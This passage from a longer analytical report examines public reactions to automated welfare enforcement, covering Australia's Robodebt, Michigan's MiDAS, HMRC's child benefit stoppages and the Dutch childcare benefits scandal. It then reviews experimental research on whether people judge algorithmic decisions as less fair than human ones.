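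### What the complaints, payments and polls show

Judging by official complaints, few people objected. The Ombudsman received 331 complaints about these debts between November 2016 and March 2017, according to an official answer published by the Parliament of Australia. A Senate committee report, Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, puts the number of people affected in those months at 200,000 or more. That is about one complaint for every 600 people.

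About 88 per cent of the people with unlawful Robodebt debts paid at least part of them or had the money taken. If paying fines showed that drivers accept speed cameras, the same reasoning would show that Australians accepted Robodebt.

The reasons Robodebt recipients stayed silent are fairly clear. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients could not tell whether it was wrong. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that people often could not resolve the matter at a Centrelink office or by phone. Many were also ashamed. Justice Murphy read 680 objections to the first class action settlement and was struck by how many people said they were hurt at being branded welfare cheats. Some had thought about suicide, and one mother told the court that her son had killed himself after a demand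 for money she says he did not owe.

Many people don't respond even when they could receive money by doing so. By March 2026, about 116,000 people had registered for the second settlement, out of as many as 471,000 who were potentially covered. Some of the others may not have qualified, and some may have thought the money was not worth the effort. But if only about a quarter of people respond to an offer of compensation, failing to respond to a debt letter is very weak evidence that the debt is real or that the person accepts it.

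The wider public was more divided than the scandal's later reputation suggests. In January 2017, at the height of the outcry, Essential Report's *Centrelink debt recovery* (2017) found that 48 per cent of Australians disapproved of how the government had run the programme and 36 per cent approved. Voters for the governing Liberal and National parties approved by 49 to 38 per cent, while Labor voters disapproved by 53 to 34.

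Two and a half years later, Essential Report's *Awareness of Centrelink ‘Robodebt’ program* (2019) found that 30 per cent of respondents had never heard of it. Among those who had, 58 per cent supported calls to shut it down and 32 per cent opposed them (Essential Report, *Support or oppose calls to shut down ‘Robodebt’ program*, 2019), so about 40 per cent of all respondents wanted it closed. These polls came before the government admitted that averaging was unlawful, so many of the program's supporters probably believed that the debts were real.

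There is less evidence on trust. One recipient told a Senate inquiry, "I really lost my trust in the government" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *Robodebt*, 2022). Many others who came forward probably felt the same, but they are not a representative sample of recipients. Essential Report (2017) found that the general public's trust in institutions rose slightly between September 2016 and January 2017. The largest gains were for the federal police, the High Court and state parliaments, none of which ran the scheme. The poll therefore shows only that the outcry did not immediately damage trust in public institutions generally. No survey seems to have measured recipients' trust before and after they got a letter.

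### Did people reject the machine or the demand?

One reading is that Australians rejected a machine in a position of authority. The nickname "robo-debt" supports this, since it came from the automated system that matched the data and sent the letters. Some of the first complaints to journalists were that Centrelink had removed human oversight from the process. A recipient whom Glenn calls Ms D asked online for a reassessment and says she got a text at 2 a.m. the next day confirming the debt. She later handed in her payslips, and a staff member cut the debt from A$2,203.24 to A$332.21.

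The other reading is that people objected to a false demand that they had to disprove, and would have objected whoever sent it. Recipients' words mostly fit this reading better. The Senate witness complained of "your government saying something that's just not true". Button wants criminal charges against the people who designed the scheme.

The scheme's history lets us partly separate the effect of automation from that of the reversed burden, because the two were introduced at different times. The older data matching, in which an officer investigated before raising any debt, had caused no comparable scandal. From July 2015, staff applied the Robodebt method by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. If the reversed burden alone were enough to cause an outcry, the outcry should have started then, but it started in the months after September 2016, when the automated system began sending 20,000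 letters a week.

The timing seems to support the first reading, but the automated system also reached far more people. The manual phase covered roughly 2,000 cases a week, about a tenth of the later rate, so false debts may have looked like isolated mistakes. The timing alone cannot separate dislike of automation from the effect of sending ten times as many letters.

Later events favour the second reading. The online system worked so badly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with enquiries. More human contact did not make the averaged debts acceptable to the people fighting them, and the court cases that ended the scheme were about whether an average could prove a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, a plain explanation of how each automated process works, and published rules that independent experts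 could check, but it did not ask the government to give up automation.

Another Centrelink practice suggests that unlawfulness alone does not provoke people. From 1991 to 2020, the agency spread a person's earnings across two or more fortnights if it was unclear exactly when they had been earned, a method called income apportionment. The Ombudsman found in 2023 that this was also unlawful. SBS News reports that it may have affected 5.5 million debts worth about A$4.4 billion, more than twice the value of the Robodebt debts. Yet the practice caused no similar revolt in almost 30 years. Apportionment moved income between neighbouring fortnights, so its errors were probably smaller and harder to notice than a Robodebt demand for thousands of dollars from someone who had earned nothing while on benefit.

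The second reading is therefore better, once "unlawful" is replaced by "visibly false". But automation also mattered, because it made it easy to send doubtful demands to hundreds of thousands of people and removed the officers who might have noticed that a security guard's shifts varied. The most informative case would be an automated system that sent debt notices only when it had good evidence of fortnightly income. Centrelink never ran one, so we can't tell from Robodebt whether Australians would have accepted it.

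### Michigan and Britain

Michigan had made a similar mistake earlier. From October 2013 its unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When records did not match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to answer. If they did not answer, it could classify the claim as fraud and demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. It also spread a worker's earnings evenly across three months, much as Robodebt spread them across a year.

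The agency later reviewed its decisions from the period up to August 2015. It found that 85 per cent of about 40,000 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of about 22,600 findings made with some staff involvement. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so the gap can't be confidently attributed to staff involvement alone. Still, the 44 per cent error rate shows that human involvement is a poor safeguard when staff start from the same bad evidence. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action. The claimants argued that the state had denied them due process by taking their money without proper notice or a chance to respond. Claimants in the Australian class action argued instead that the averaged debts had no legal basis.

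In 2025, the British tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country and not come back. The records were incomplete. Some parents had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, where no British border check recorded their return, and others had booked a flight but never boarded it. HMRC stopped the payments before asking parents to prove that they still lived in the UK. During a pilot, it had compared the travel data with payroll records, which would have shown that many parents were still working in Britain, but it dropped that check when it expanded the scheme.

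HMRC apologised within weeks of the first news reports, whereas the Australian government defended Robodebt for almost three years after the outcry began. The British error was easier to expose, since parents wrongly recorded as having emigrated could see the mistake immediately, while few people can check a benefit calculation from five years ago. HMRC kept using the travel data, but it brought back the payroll check and now gives parents a month to reply before it stops their payments.

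## Neutrality and discrimination: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Robodebt used the same formula on everyone whose records did not match, but the false debts fell on people with irregular work. Such a system is neutral in the sense of consistency, because it applies one rule to everyone. It fails a second standard, equal burden, which requires that no group face more checks, costs or mistakes than another without a good reason. People who praise cameras as neutral usually mean consistency, while people who complain of discrimination often mean unequal burden.

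The Dutch childcare allowance shows how a consistent rule can burden people unequally. The government reimburses part of a family's childcare costs, from 33.3 per cent for high-income families to as much as 96 per cent for low-income ones, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). For years, the tax authority could demand a whole year's allowance back over a missing signature. If two families at opposite ends of that range each had a childcare bill of €20,000 and forgot to sign the contract, the low-income family could have to repay €19,200 and the high-income family €6,660.

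| | Low-income family | High-income family |
|---|---|---|
| Share reimbursed | 96% | 33.3% |
| Allowance received | €19,200 | €6,660 |
| Family's own contribution | €800 | €13,340 |
| Repayment for the missing signature | €19,200 | €6,660 |

The authority treats the two mistakes identically, yet the poorer family has to repay almost three times as much.

### A law without exceptions

*Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, traces the scandal to the law that set up the benefits system in 2005. Parents receive the allowance in advance, and the benefits department of the Tax and Customs Administration later calculates how much they were entitled to. The Council of State, which advises on bills and is also the highest court for these disputes, had recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The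 cabinet refused, arguing in effect that the department had so many payments to make that it should "operate like a machine".

In 2013 the media revealed that a Bulgarian gang had collected housing and healthcare benefits using fake addresses. The gang had not claimed childcare allowance, but the junior finance minister, Frans Weekers, told the department's staff to fight fraud harder across the board. The department received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup the money every year by reducing incorrect benefit awards. Amnesty International argues that this encouraged officials to seize as much as they could, whether or not their accusations were right.

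### How the risk model selected parents

From 2013 the department used a learned model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International, relying mainly on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, describes how it worked:

1. Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the department had classed as correct or incorrect.
2. The model had several dozen risk factors. An application that met one of them got one or more points, depending on the factor's weight. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship.
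3. The total was the application's risk score. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically.
4. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, and the department suspended the parents' payments.
5. The official could ask for more evidence and label the parent a fraudster, but had no information about why the score was high.

Every application went through the same formula, but two applications that differed only in the parent's citizenship could get different scores. The government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International rightly rejected this. A yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship separates people by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike.

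Only parents who live in the country legally can claim, so a better defence would be that citizenship is relevant to entitlement. That might justify checking a foreign parent's residence permit, but not assuming that foreign parents are more likely to get their childcare hours wrong. The Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that the model had processed data in a discriminatory way, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

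Training a model on past checks can also make two groups appear to have different error rates when their rates are the same. For example, suppose 9,000 citizens and 1,000 non-citizens apply, and exactly 10 per cent of each group's applications contain mistakes. If officials check 5 per cent of the citizens and 20 per cent of the non-citizens, they find 45 mistakes among the citizens and 20 among the non-citizens. If developers then count every unchecked application as correct, the error rate appears to be 0.5 per cent for citizens and 2 per cent for non-citizens. A model trained on these records would treat non-citizens as four times as risky, and the next round of checks, selected by the model, would seem to confirm this. It is unclear how far this happened in the Netherlands.

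### The human rights institute's figures

In 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published an analysis of all childcare allowance applications from 2014 and 2018. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* reports that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face some kind of check. In 2014 the risk model was eight times as likely to select them. Officials were also seven times as likely to give them a label of "intentional/gross negligence", and still five times as likely in 2018.

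These figures are strong evidence of unequal burden, but they do not show that the citizenship factor caused it. Many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens and would have gained no points from that factor. The eightfold difference also dates from 2014, two years before the period for which the Data Protection Authority established that the model used citizenship. The department may have used it earlier, or other factors, such as low income, may have been more common among parents of foreign descent. Removing citizenship from the model might therefore have left much of the difference.

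Some of the sevenfold disparity in the officials' label may have come from the model, whose own disparity was eightfold. Officials gave the label to people who already owed money, and a parent whom the model had selected was more likely to end up in debt. The similar figures therefore don't show that the model and the officials were about equally biased.

According to the institute's chair, Jacobine Geel, the figures were enough to shift the burden of proof, so when parents complained of discrimination, the tax authority would have to show in each case that it had not discriminated.

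### What officials did without the model

Some of the worst treatment did not depend on the model. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to find "facilitators", people who organised large-scale fraud, such as the owners of a dishonest childminding agency. If the team suspected an agency, the authority could stop the allowances of every parent who used it before looking at any of their cases. Senior officials described an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of these parents were in the wrong. They knew that the other 20 per cent would suffer too, and they had no figures to support the split.

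The best-known case, CAF 11, involved about 300 families. Investigators found no evidence of fraud at the childcare organisation, but the department pursued the parents anyway. By Christmas 2019, 280 of the 287 parents had received compensation. This makes the 80/20 assumption look very implausible, although the compensation was for biased treatment and does not prove that 98 per cent of the applications were correct.

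Officials also searched their databases by nationality. After a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. These searches failed on consistency as well as equal burden, because officials did not investigate every Dutch applicant when a few Dutch people came under suspicion. Amnesty International reports that civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest", a phrase that did not come from an algorithm.

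The gross negligence label made the debts much harder to pay. Most people in debt to the department could ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford. People with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal monthly instalments, which would be €800 each for the poorer family in the example. If they fell behind, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label from 2012 to 2019. In a later sample, the label was unjustified by current standards in 94 per cent of cases. That figure includes cases in which officials had not properly recorded their reasons or explained them to the parent, so it does not mean that 94 per cent were innocent.

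An internal memo from 2016 proposed giving the label automatically, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000. Amnesty International treats the proposal as something the authority did, but the earlier parliamentary inquiry could not establish what became of it. If officials did apply it, they were using a cruder rule than anything in the risk model, and it would have given the label to both families in the example.

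### The whole allowance for a small mistake

The law did not explicitly require officials to reclaim the whole allowance. In 2009 the department asked the government's lawyer, the State Advocate, what it could do if parents had not paid their own share of the childcare bill. He recommended judging each case on its merits and thought a partial allowance was possible, but he called reclaiming the whole allowance "arguable". The department chose to reclaim the whole allowance and later did the same for administrative errors.

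The courts then made the policy hard to change. Weekers at first wanted parents in one case to pay only the contribution they had missed. In December 2012 the Council of State let full recovery stand, and his officials advised him that he had no other legal option left. The department had gone to court to get a precedent for its interpretation, and it then treated the ruling as a constraint.

In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the missing contribution. If the poorer family in the example had failed to pay its share, this would have cut its debt from €19,200 to €800. Officials at the social affairs ministry, which was responsible for childcare policy, opposed the change, and neither minister pursued it. The Council of State reversed its position in October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate repayments that December.

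### Model, law or officials

The table assigns each harm to its main source.

| Harm | Main source |
|---|---|
| Foreign parents selected for checks because of their citizenship | The model, using a factor that people chose to include |
| Allowances stopped for whole groups of parents | Officials |
| Investigations of everyone with a certain nationality | Officials |
| Whole allowance reclaimed for a small error | Officials' reading of the law, upheld by the courts |
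| No exception for extreme cases | The law |
| No affordable repayment plan | Officials' use of the gross negligence label |

The model influenced which parents were suspected, and the repayment rule determined how much a mistake would cost them. If the department had kept the model but reclaimed only what parents really owed, foreign parents would still have faced discrimination, but far fewer families would have been ruined. If it had dropped the model but kept the rule, it would have ruined other families, and probably many of the same ones through its group investigations.

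The number of affected parents who came to officials' attention through the model is unknown. The 2020 inquiry did not investigate risk profiles because the Data Protection Authority had already covered them. Amnesty International, despite the title of its report, calls the model "a small but important and underreported aspect" of the scandal.

The scandal is weaker evidence about AI authority than its reputation suggests. After the model selected a parent, an official made the decision, so the model did not issue the demands itself. For years, parents could not find out that the model existed or how it worked, so they could hardly have been objecting to it. They were angry at the time about losing their allowance, owing huge sums and getting no explanation.

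### Two inquiries and a resignation

The 2020 inquiry concluded that the tax authority, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law, and that parents "never had a chance". Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. It also admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or second nationality.

A second parliamentary inquiry examined how the government fought social security fraud more generally. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"; Dutch House of Representatives, 2024), found that all three branches of government had failed and that using data to fight fraud had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also blamed MPs and journalists for pushing a tough line, and warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow". Its recommendations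 included a right to personal contact with the government and legal accountability for discrimination by the state.

The electoral effect was small. Two months after the cabinet fell, Rutte's party won 34 of the 150 seats in parliament, one more than before, and he remained prime minister. The two MPs best known for exposing the scandal, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, belonged to parties that lost seats. The pandemic dominated the campaign, so the result does not show that voters approved of what had happened.

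Trust in the Dutch parliament fell sharply in national surveys over the next two years. But trust had been unusually high in 2020, as often happens at the start of a crisis, and the fall coincided with the longest cabinet formation in Dutch history and a jump in energy prices. No study seems to have isolated the scandal's effect on political trust.

### Compensation in 2026

In 2020 the government expected a few thousand victims. By the end of 2025 it had assessed more than 69,000 applications, according to a letter published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). About 44,000 people received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each got at least €30,000, and the average was about €40,400, according to answers to parliamentary questions posted on berthub.eu.

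The number of victims is now in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people closely involved, that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 had not been victims. The government had compensated parents if the authority had stopped their allowance without first sending a letter giving them a chance to respond. Records showed that the authority had sent many of them letters, but the politicians in charge did not let staff use those records. The ministry did not explicitly deny this, and said it could not give a well-founded number without reassessing every file. It will not ask for the money back, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

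If NRC's sources are right, the total of 44,000 greatly overstates how many families the authority mistreated. But the quick first test also rejected 14,805 parents whom the government later recognised as victims after a full assessment, according to official answers published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

Parents can also claim for further damage, such as harm to their health, in two ways. They can list their losses on a government website, where they can get an offer within a month, or go to a foundation, where a "listening writer" writes down their story. The foundation route takes about three times as long and in some regions starts with a waiting list. Four in five choose the foundation, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), although both routes calculate damages on the same principles. This looks like the desire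 for voice that drew New Jersey's accident victims to arbitration hearings. Some parents may also distrust a government website or hope that a writer will get them more money.

The foundation settles about 300 claims a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline. The government expects to miss it, and each year of delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026). The budget for the whole operation is approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

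It could rise further. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the MPs Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government in December about a new ruling that holds the state liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

### Secret models and fair ones

Outsiders must be able to examine a model to tell whether it burdens groups equally. Lack of access was the central problem in the case of SyRI (System Risk Indication), which linked records from many Dutch agencies to flag people for possible fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The state refused to publish the model or its risk indicators because people might learn to evade it. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted fighting fraud as a legitimate aim but found the system too opaque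 for anyone to check. They noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem" neighbourhoods, which created a risk of bias against poorer people and immigrants, but they did not find that discrimination had occurred. They also held that a risk report could significantly affect someone's private life even though an official still had to investigate.

*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, Smart Check, for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city left out nationality, gender and age, chose a type of model whose scores staff could explain, and consulted outside experts and welfare recipients. The first version still wrongly flagged immigrants more often than Dutch people, so the developers reweighted the training data until the difference shrank. In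 a 2023 pilot on real applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. It also failed to reduce the number of investigations, one of its main aims, and the city abandoned it. The experiment shows that leaving out sensitive characteristics is not enough to prevent bias and that a model that passes a fairness test on old data can still be unfair to new applicants, though it does not prove that a fair model is impossible.

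### People who expect machines to be fairer

Despite such cases, people who expect officials to be biased may reasonably prefer a machine. In Ralph's American survey, presenting cameras as an alternative to police stops raised support for them.

In *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, Miller and Keiser (2021) tested this idea with a survey experiment on red-light cameras. They varied what respondents read about the racial make-up of a police force, then compared attitudes to officers and cameras. Black respondents were more favourable to the cameras when the force did not represent them. This suggests that support for a machine partly reflects distrust of the people it would replace. The same cameras could therefore become less popular among Black residents if a city hired more Black officers. Respondents were reacting to a described situation and did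 not face real fines.

*Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination* (Jago and Laurin, 2022) reports seven studies in which people tended to assume that algorithms discriminate less than humans, because they saw algorithms as more accurate and less emotional. People who expected to be discriminated against were more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them. The assumption behind this preference can be wrong. A Dutch parent of Ghanaian origin who feared prejudiced officials might have been glad that a computer was selecting the cases, without knowing that it added points for foreign citizenship.

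*Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed* (Claudy, Aquino and Graso, 2022) examined whether people want a human or an AI to allocate scarce resources. Participants valued impartiality and thought AI was more capable of it than humans, but they still preferred a human to decide. The preference reversed when the researchers drew attention to possible human bias. A survey on AI in government could therefore find a preference for either humans or AI, depending on whether it mentions prejudiced officials first.

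Expectations about machines also affect how people react to discrimination. In eight studies, Bigman and colleagues (2022) described gender discrimination in hiring and varied whether a person or an algorithm was responsible. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* reports that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated, because they did not think it had a prejudiced motive. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible. The harm to the women who missed out on a job was the same in either case, so a lack of outrage is poor evidence that an automated system treats groups equally.

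All these studies measured attitudes to described or expected decisions. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) also measured how people felt about the results. In this online experiment, participants earned money and then chose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute it among them, and more than 60 per cent chose the algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to choose it to avoid bias, but concern about biased decisions did not explain the choice.

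Participants, however, rated decisions made by humans more favourably. Their ratings depended mostly on how much money they got and whether the division matched their own idea of fairness. They tolerated a division they disagreed with if they could see some principle behind it, but reacted very negatively to one that fitted no principle of fairness. Polling people on whether they would rather have an algorithm decide therefore doesn't measure how they will feel about its decision. The stakes in the experiment were small, but the strongest reaction fits the Dutch case well, because it is hard to name any principle of fairness under which a parent who forgot a signature should repay €19,200.

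## Whether people object to the machine itself

The Dutch and Australian scandals cannot show how much of the anger was about machines, because both combined automation with other things people could object to. Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof and multiplied the number of letters, while in the Netherlands officials and a harsh repayment rule caused much of the harm. Neither country had a comparison group of similar people who received the same demands, on the same evidence, from an official.

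A vignette experiment provides that comparison. Each participant reads one randomly assigned version of a short case description. Researchers might describe a security guard whom an agency asks to repay A$3,777. Half the participants read that a compliance officer calculated the debt, and the other half read that a computer program did. The rest of the text is identical. Because the two groups should be alike on average, a difference in their fairness ratings too large for chance must come from the change of decision-maker. The fairness gap is the average rating for the officer's decision minus the average for the program's.

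Researchers can vary other details at the same time. If half of each group reads that the guard won his case and half that he lost, there are four versions, and researchers can calculate the gap separately for good and bad news.

The researchers control the text but not what readers imagine. Someone who reads "computer program" may picture more accurate sums, a cheaper process or nobody to phone, and the gap between reactions to the human and to the machine reflects all of these together. Some experimenters try to make readers' assumptions about the two more alike. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, described either a personnel manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data.

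### Conflicting results up to 2021

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for resistance to relying on an algorithm even when it performs better than people do. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines "algorithm appreciation" as a greater willingness to follow the same advice when it comes from an algorithm. Both terms come from research on advice, which people are free to ignore, so they apply only loosely to fines and debt notices.

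*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies available by March 2021, of which 14 compared human with algorithmic decisions, with mixed results. In one of the 14, 54 per cent of respondents expected AI to make the fairer decision and 33 per cent expected a human to. In another, people rated university admissions as fairer when an algorithm decided. Studies of criminal justice and hiring mostly favoured humans, and two studies found no significant difference.

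An experiment in Germany and the United States suggests how these results could all be right. Participants rated algorithms higher for consistency and humans higher for personableness, so an overall rating may depend on which quality people think of in a given case. The studies also measured fairness differently, some with a single question and others with scales designed for human decisions.

### Simple and complex tasks

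The type of task accounts for much of the disagreement. In an American experiment by Lee (2018), participants judged algorithms about as fair as humans at mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. They found evaluation by a machine dehumanising and thought machines lacked intuition, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025).

Nagtegaal (2021), in *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, found a similar division among 109 Dutch and 126 British public employees. For simple management decisions, they rated the procedure as fairer when an algorithm decided, but for complex ones, when a manager was involved. The samples were small, and the participants were judging how employers treat staff, not how a state treats citizens.

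A much larger meta-analysis, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, found a similar pattern. It combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task required personalisation (attention to the individual's circumstances). People preferred AI only where it seemed capable and the task needed little personalisation. With eight outliers removed, their average preference for AI in those settings was small (d = 0.27). In the other three combinations people preferred humans, with averages between −0.36 and −0.47.

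Measuring a car's speed fits the favourable combination well, but people may disagree about how much personalisation a task needs. The British drivers Wells studied wanted an officer to consider the circumstances, so they did not see issuing a speeding fine as a simple task. Robodebt's designers treated working out a debt as simple arithmetic, when the law required evidence of what each person had earned in each fortnight.

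Hillo, Vento and Erkkila (2025), in *Algorithmic Governance*, ran survey experiments on automated decisions in child protection, a complex field, with 842 top-level Finnish administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. They varied how transparent the algorithm was and how much discretion humans kept. More transparency and more human discretion each raised perceived legitimacy in both groups, with larger effects among administrators. This fits an observation in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* that experts are often more averse to algorithms than other people. Officials' reactions may therefore be a fair guide to the direction of public opinion but exaggerate its strength.

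### High stakes and dubious inputs

The evidence does not consistently show that people object more to automated decisions when the stakes are higher. Araujo and colleagues (2020) compared human and automated decisions in the media, health and justice. Starke and colleagues report that the study found no significant overall difference in perceived fairness, but that participants thought high-impact decisions in health and justice were fairer when automated.

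*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) appears to contradict this. The paper reports nine surveys, each of roughly 400 to 540 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants saw 20 to 30 short cases about companies and moved a slider to show how far they agreed that "This decision is legitimate", on a scale from −100 to +100 whose numbers they could not see. When the cases described only the type of decision, participants rated algorithmic decisions about hiring and insurance claims 47 points lower than those about advertisements and music.

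That result compares important algorithmic decisions with trivial ones. Testing whether people objected to the machine itself requires comparing it with a human making the same decisions. One of the nine surveys varied the details of decisions made only by humans, and another varied the same details for decisions made by a computer program. The table shows how much each detail changed the average rating.

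| Detail of the case | Human decided | Program decided |
|---|---|---|
| Important decision, not a trivial one | −26 | −23 |
| Bad result, not a good one | −13 | −15 |
| Day of the week influenced the decision | −31 | −32 |
| Race influenced the decision | −40 | −42 |
| Average rating of all cases | −17 | −21 |

The two columns are nearly the same. Participants rated important decisions lower whether a human or a program made them, and they objected about as strongly to the use of race by a human as by a program. The overall difference is only four points on a 200-point scale. This comparison is weaker than a proper experiment because each survey had its own participants and the surveys ran over four months. Even so, it suggests that apparent distrust of algorithms in important matters can be a general wariness about important decisions. That would also reconcile the study with Araujo's.

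A newer experiment, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), also found that an algorithm's design strongly affects how people judge it. Participants rated a discriminatory hiring algorithm worse than every alternative on every measure, and a fair one best. These findings can be reconciled with those of Bigman and colleagues, whose participants were less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible, because people can think a decision is illegitimate without feeling angry at anyone.

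### Evidence from before the chatbots

Most of these findings concern systems much weaker than today's. The review by Starke and colleagues covers studies only up to March 2021, Nagtegaal's experiments date from the same period, and the most recent studies in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* are from 2022. Participants probably took "algorithm" to mean a scoring formula or a model built for one task.

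Many objections were about the machine's ability. In the studies where people preferred humans, the main reason was a belief that algorithms ignore context and information that is hard to quantify. That was a reasonable description of the systems of the time, but a current language model can read a claimant's letter, ask about irregular shifts and explain its conclusion, so the same objection would now be weaker.

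Newer evidence suggests that attitudes have softened. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative (d = −0.21), but in the most recent years the difference was close to zero. The change was clearest in judgements of competence. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, and most of the research was about consumers, so the findings may not hold for government.

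*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and likewise found that acceptance depends on how capable the AI is and what role it has. Courts may be slower to follow the trend, since *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) still found that people rated machine judging as less fair than human judging.

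Experiments in which a language model makes the decisions are more informative than asking people to imagine "an algorithm". PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes one in which ChatGPT made choices on behalf of some players in five games. Their human partners cooperated less when they knew ChatGPT was choosing. But ChatGPT was standing in for an equal and gave no orders. People may feel less need to be generous to someone who lets a machine play for them, yet still accept a machine's ruling on a parking fine.

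### Dislike of the machine or dislike of losing

Outcome favourability is how good a decision is for the person judging it. Almost all enforcement decisions are unfavourable to the people who receive them, so apparent dislike of the machine might be dislike of the outcome.

Choi and Chao tested this in six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, 177 students in Asia imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over credit for a project and a job offer. In the second, 421 Americans imagined a similar dispute with a colleague over a bonus. Either a manager or an AI system decided, and the participant either won or lost. The table shows how fair participants thought the decision-maker was on a seven-point scale, compared with a manager who decided in their favour.

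| Decision-maker and result | Students | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, participant wins | 0 | 0 |
| AI, participant wins | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| Manager, participant loses | −1.84 | −2.35 |
| AI, participant loses | −1.12 | −1.82 |

Losing affected ratings far more than who made the decision. It lowered the manager's rating by about two points, whereas the largest difference between the manager and the AI was 0.72. So the hypothesis is partly right, because people who have just lost will complain about almost any decision-maker. But losing did not turn them against the AI in particular. Losers rated the AI as fairer than the manager, while winners rated the two about equally (the small differences in the table are not statistically significant).

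In later experiments, employees imagined that they had caused a car accident and faced suspension or dismissal. Those who imagined being dismissed again thought the AI was fairer, and were therefore more willing to accept the decision. Choi and Chao attribute the result to a belief that AI has no emotions, which makes a rejection seem less personal. The advantage shrank when they reminded participants that AI can be biased, so a well-publicised scandal about bias might eliminate it.

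*Thumbs Up or Down*, a set of eleven studies of how consumers react to acceptances and rejections, found that people were less pleased with good news from an algorithm than from a human, and that the difference was smaller for bad news. The proposed explanation is that people find it easier to take credit for a success when a human has recognised it. The two sets of experiments differ on whether people react better to the machine or to the human, but in both the machine does better, relative to a human, when the news is bad. If that holds outside the laboratory, fines and refusals should be easier to automate than prizes and promotions.

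A result can also please or offend people who have nothing to gain from it. Liu and Moore (2025) found that people's judgements of an AI decision-maker depend partly on whether its decision agrees with their own beliefs. The Australian polls on Robodebt may reflect this, since supporters of the governing parties were much more likely to approve of the scheme.

Experiments also often fail to separate unfavourable decisions from wrong ones. In one of Martin and Waldman's surveys, a bad result lowered ratings by 60 points for trivial decisions but by only 27 points for important ones. A bad result in a trivial case might be a playlist unlike anything the user enjoys, which is clearly a mistake. In an important case, it might be a rejected application for a grocery store job, which could well have been the right decision. Robodebt resembled the playlist case, because recipients who had declared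 their income correctly could see that something had gone wrong. Experiments in which people lose fairly are therefore a poor guide to Robodebt, but a better one to ordinary speeding fines.

### People who took orders from robots

People who rate a machine as unfair may still obey it. Several laboratories have tested obedience directly by having a robot give the orders.

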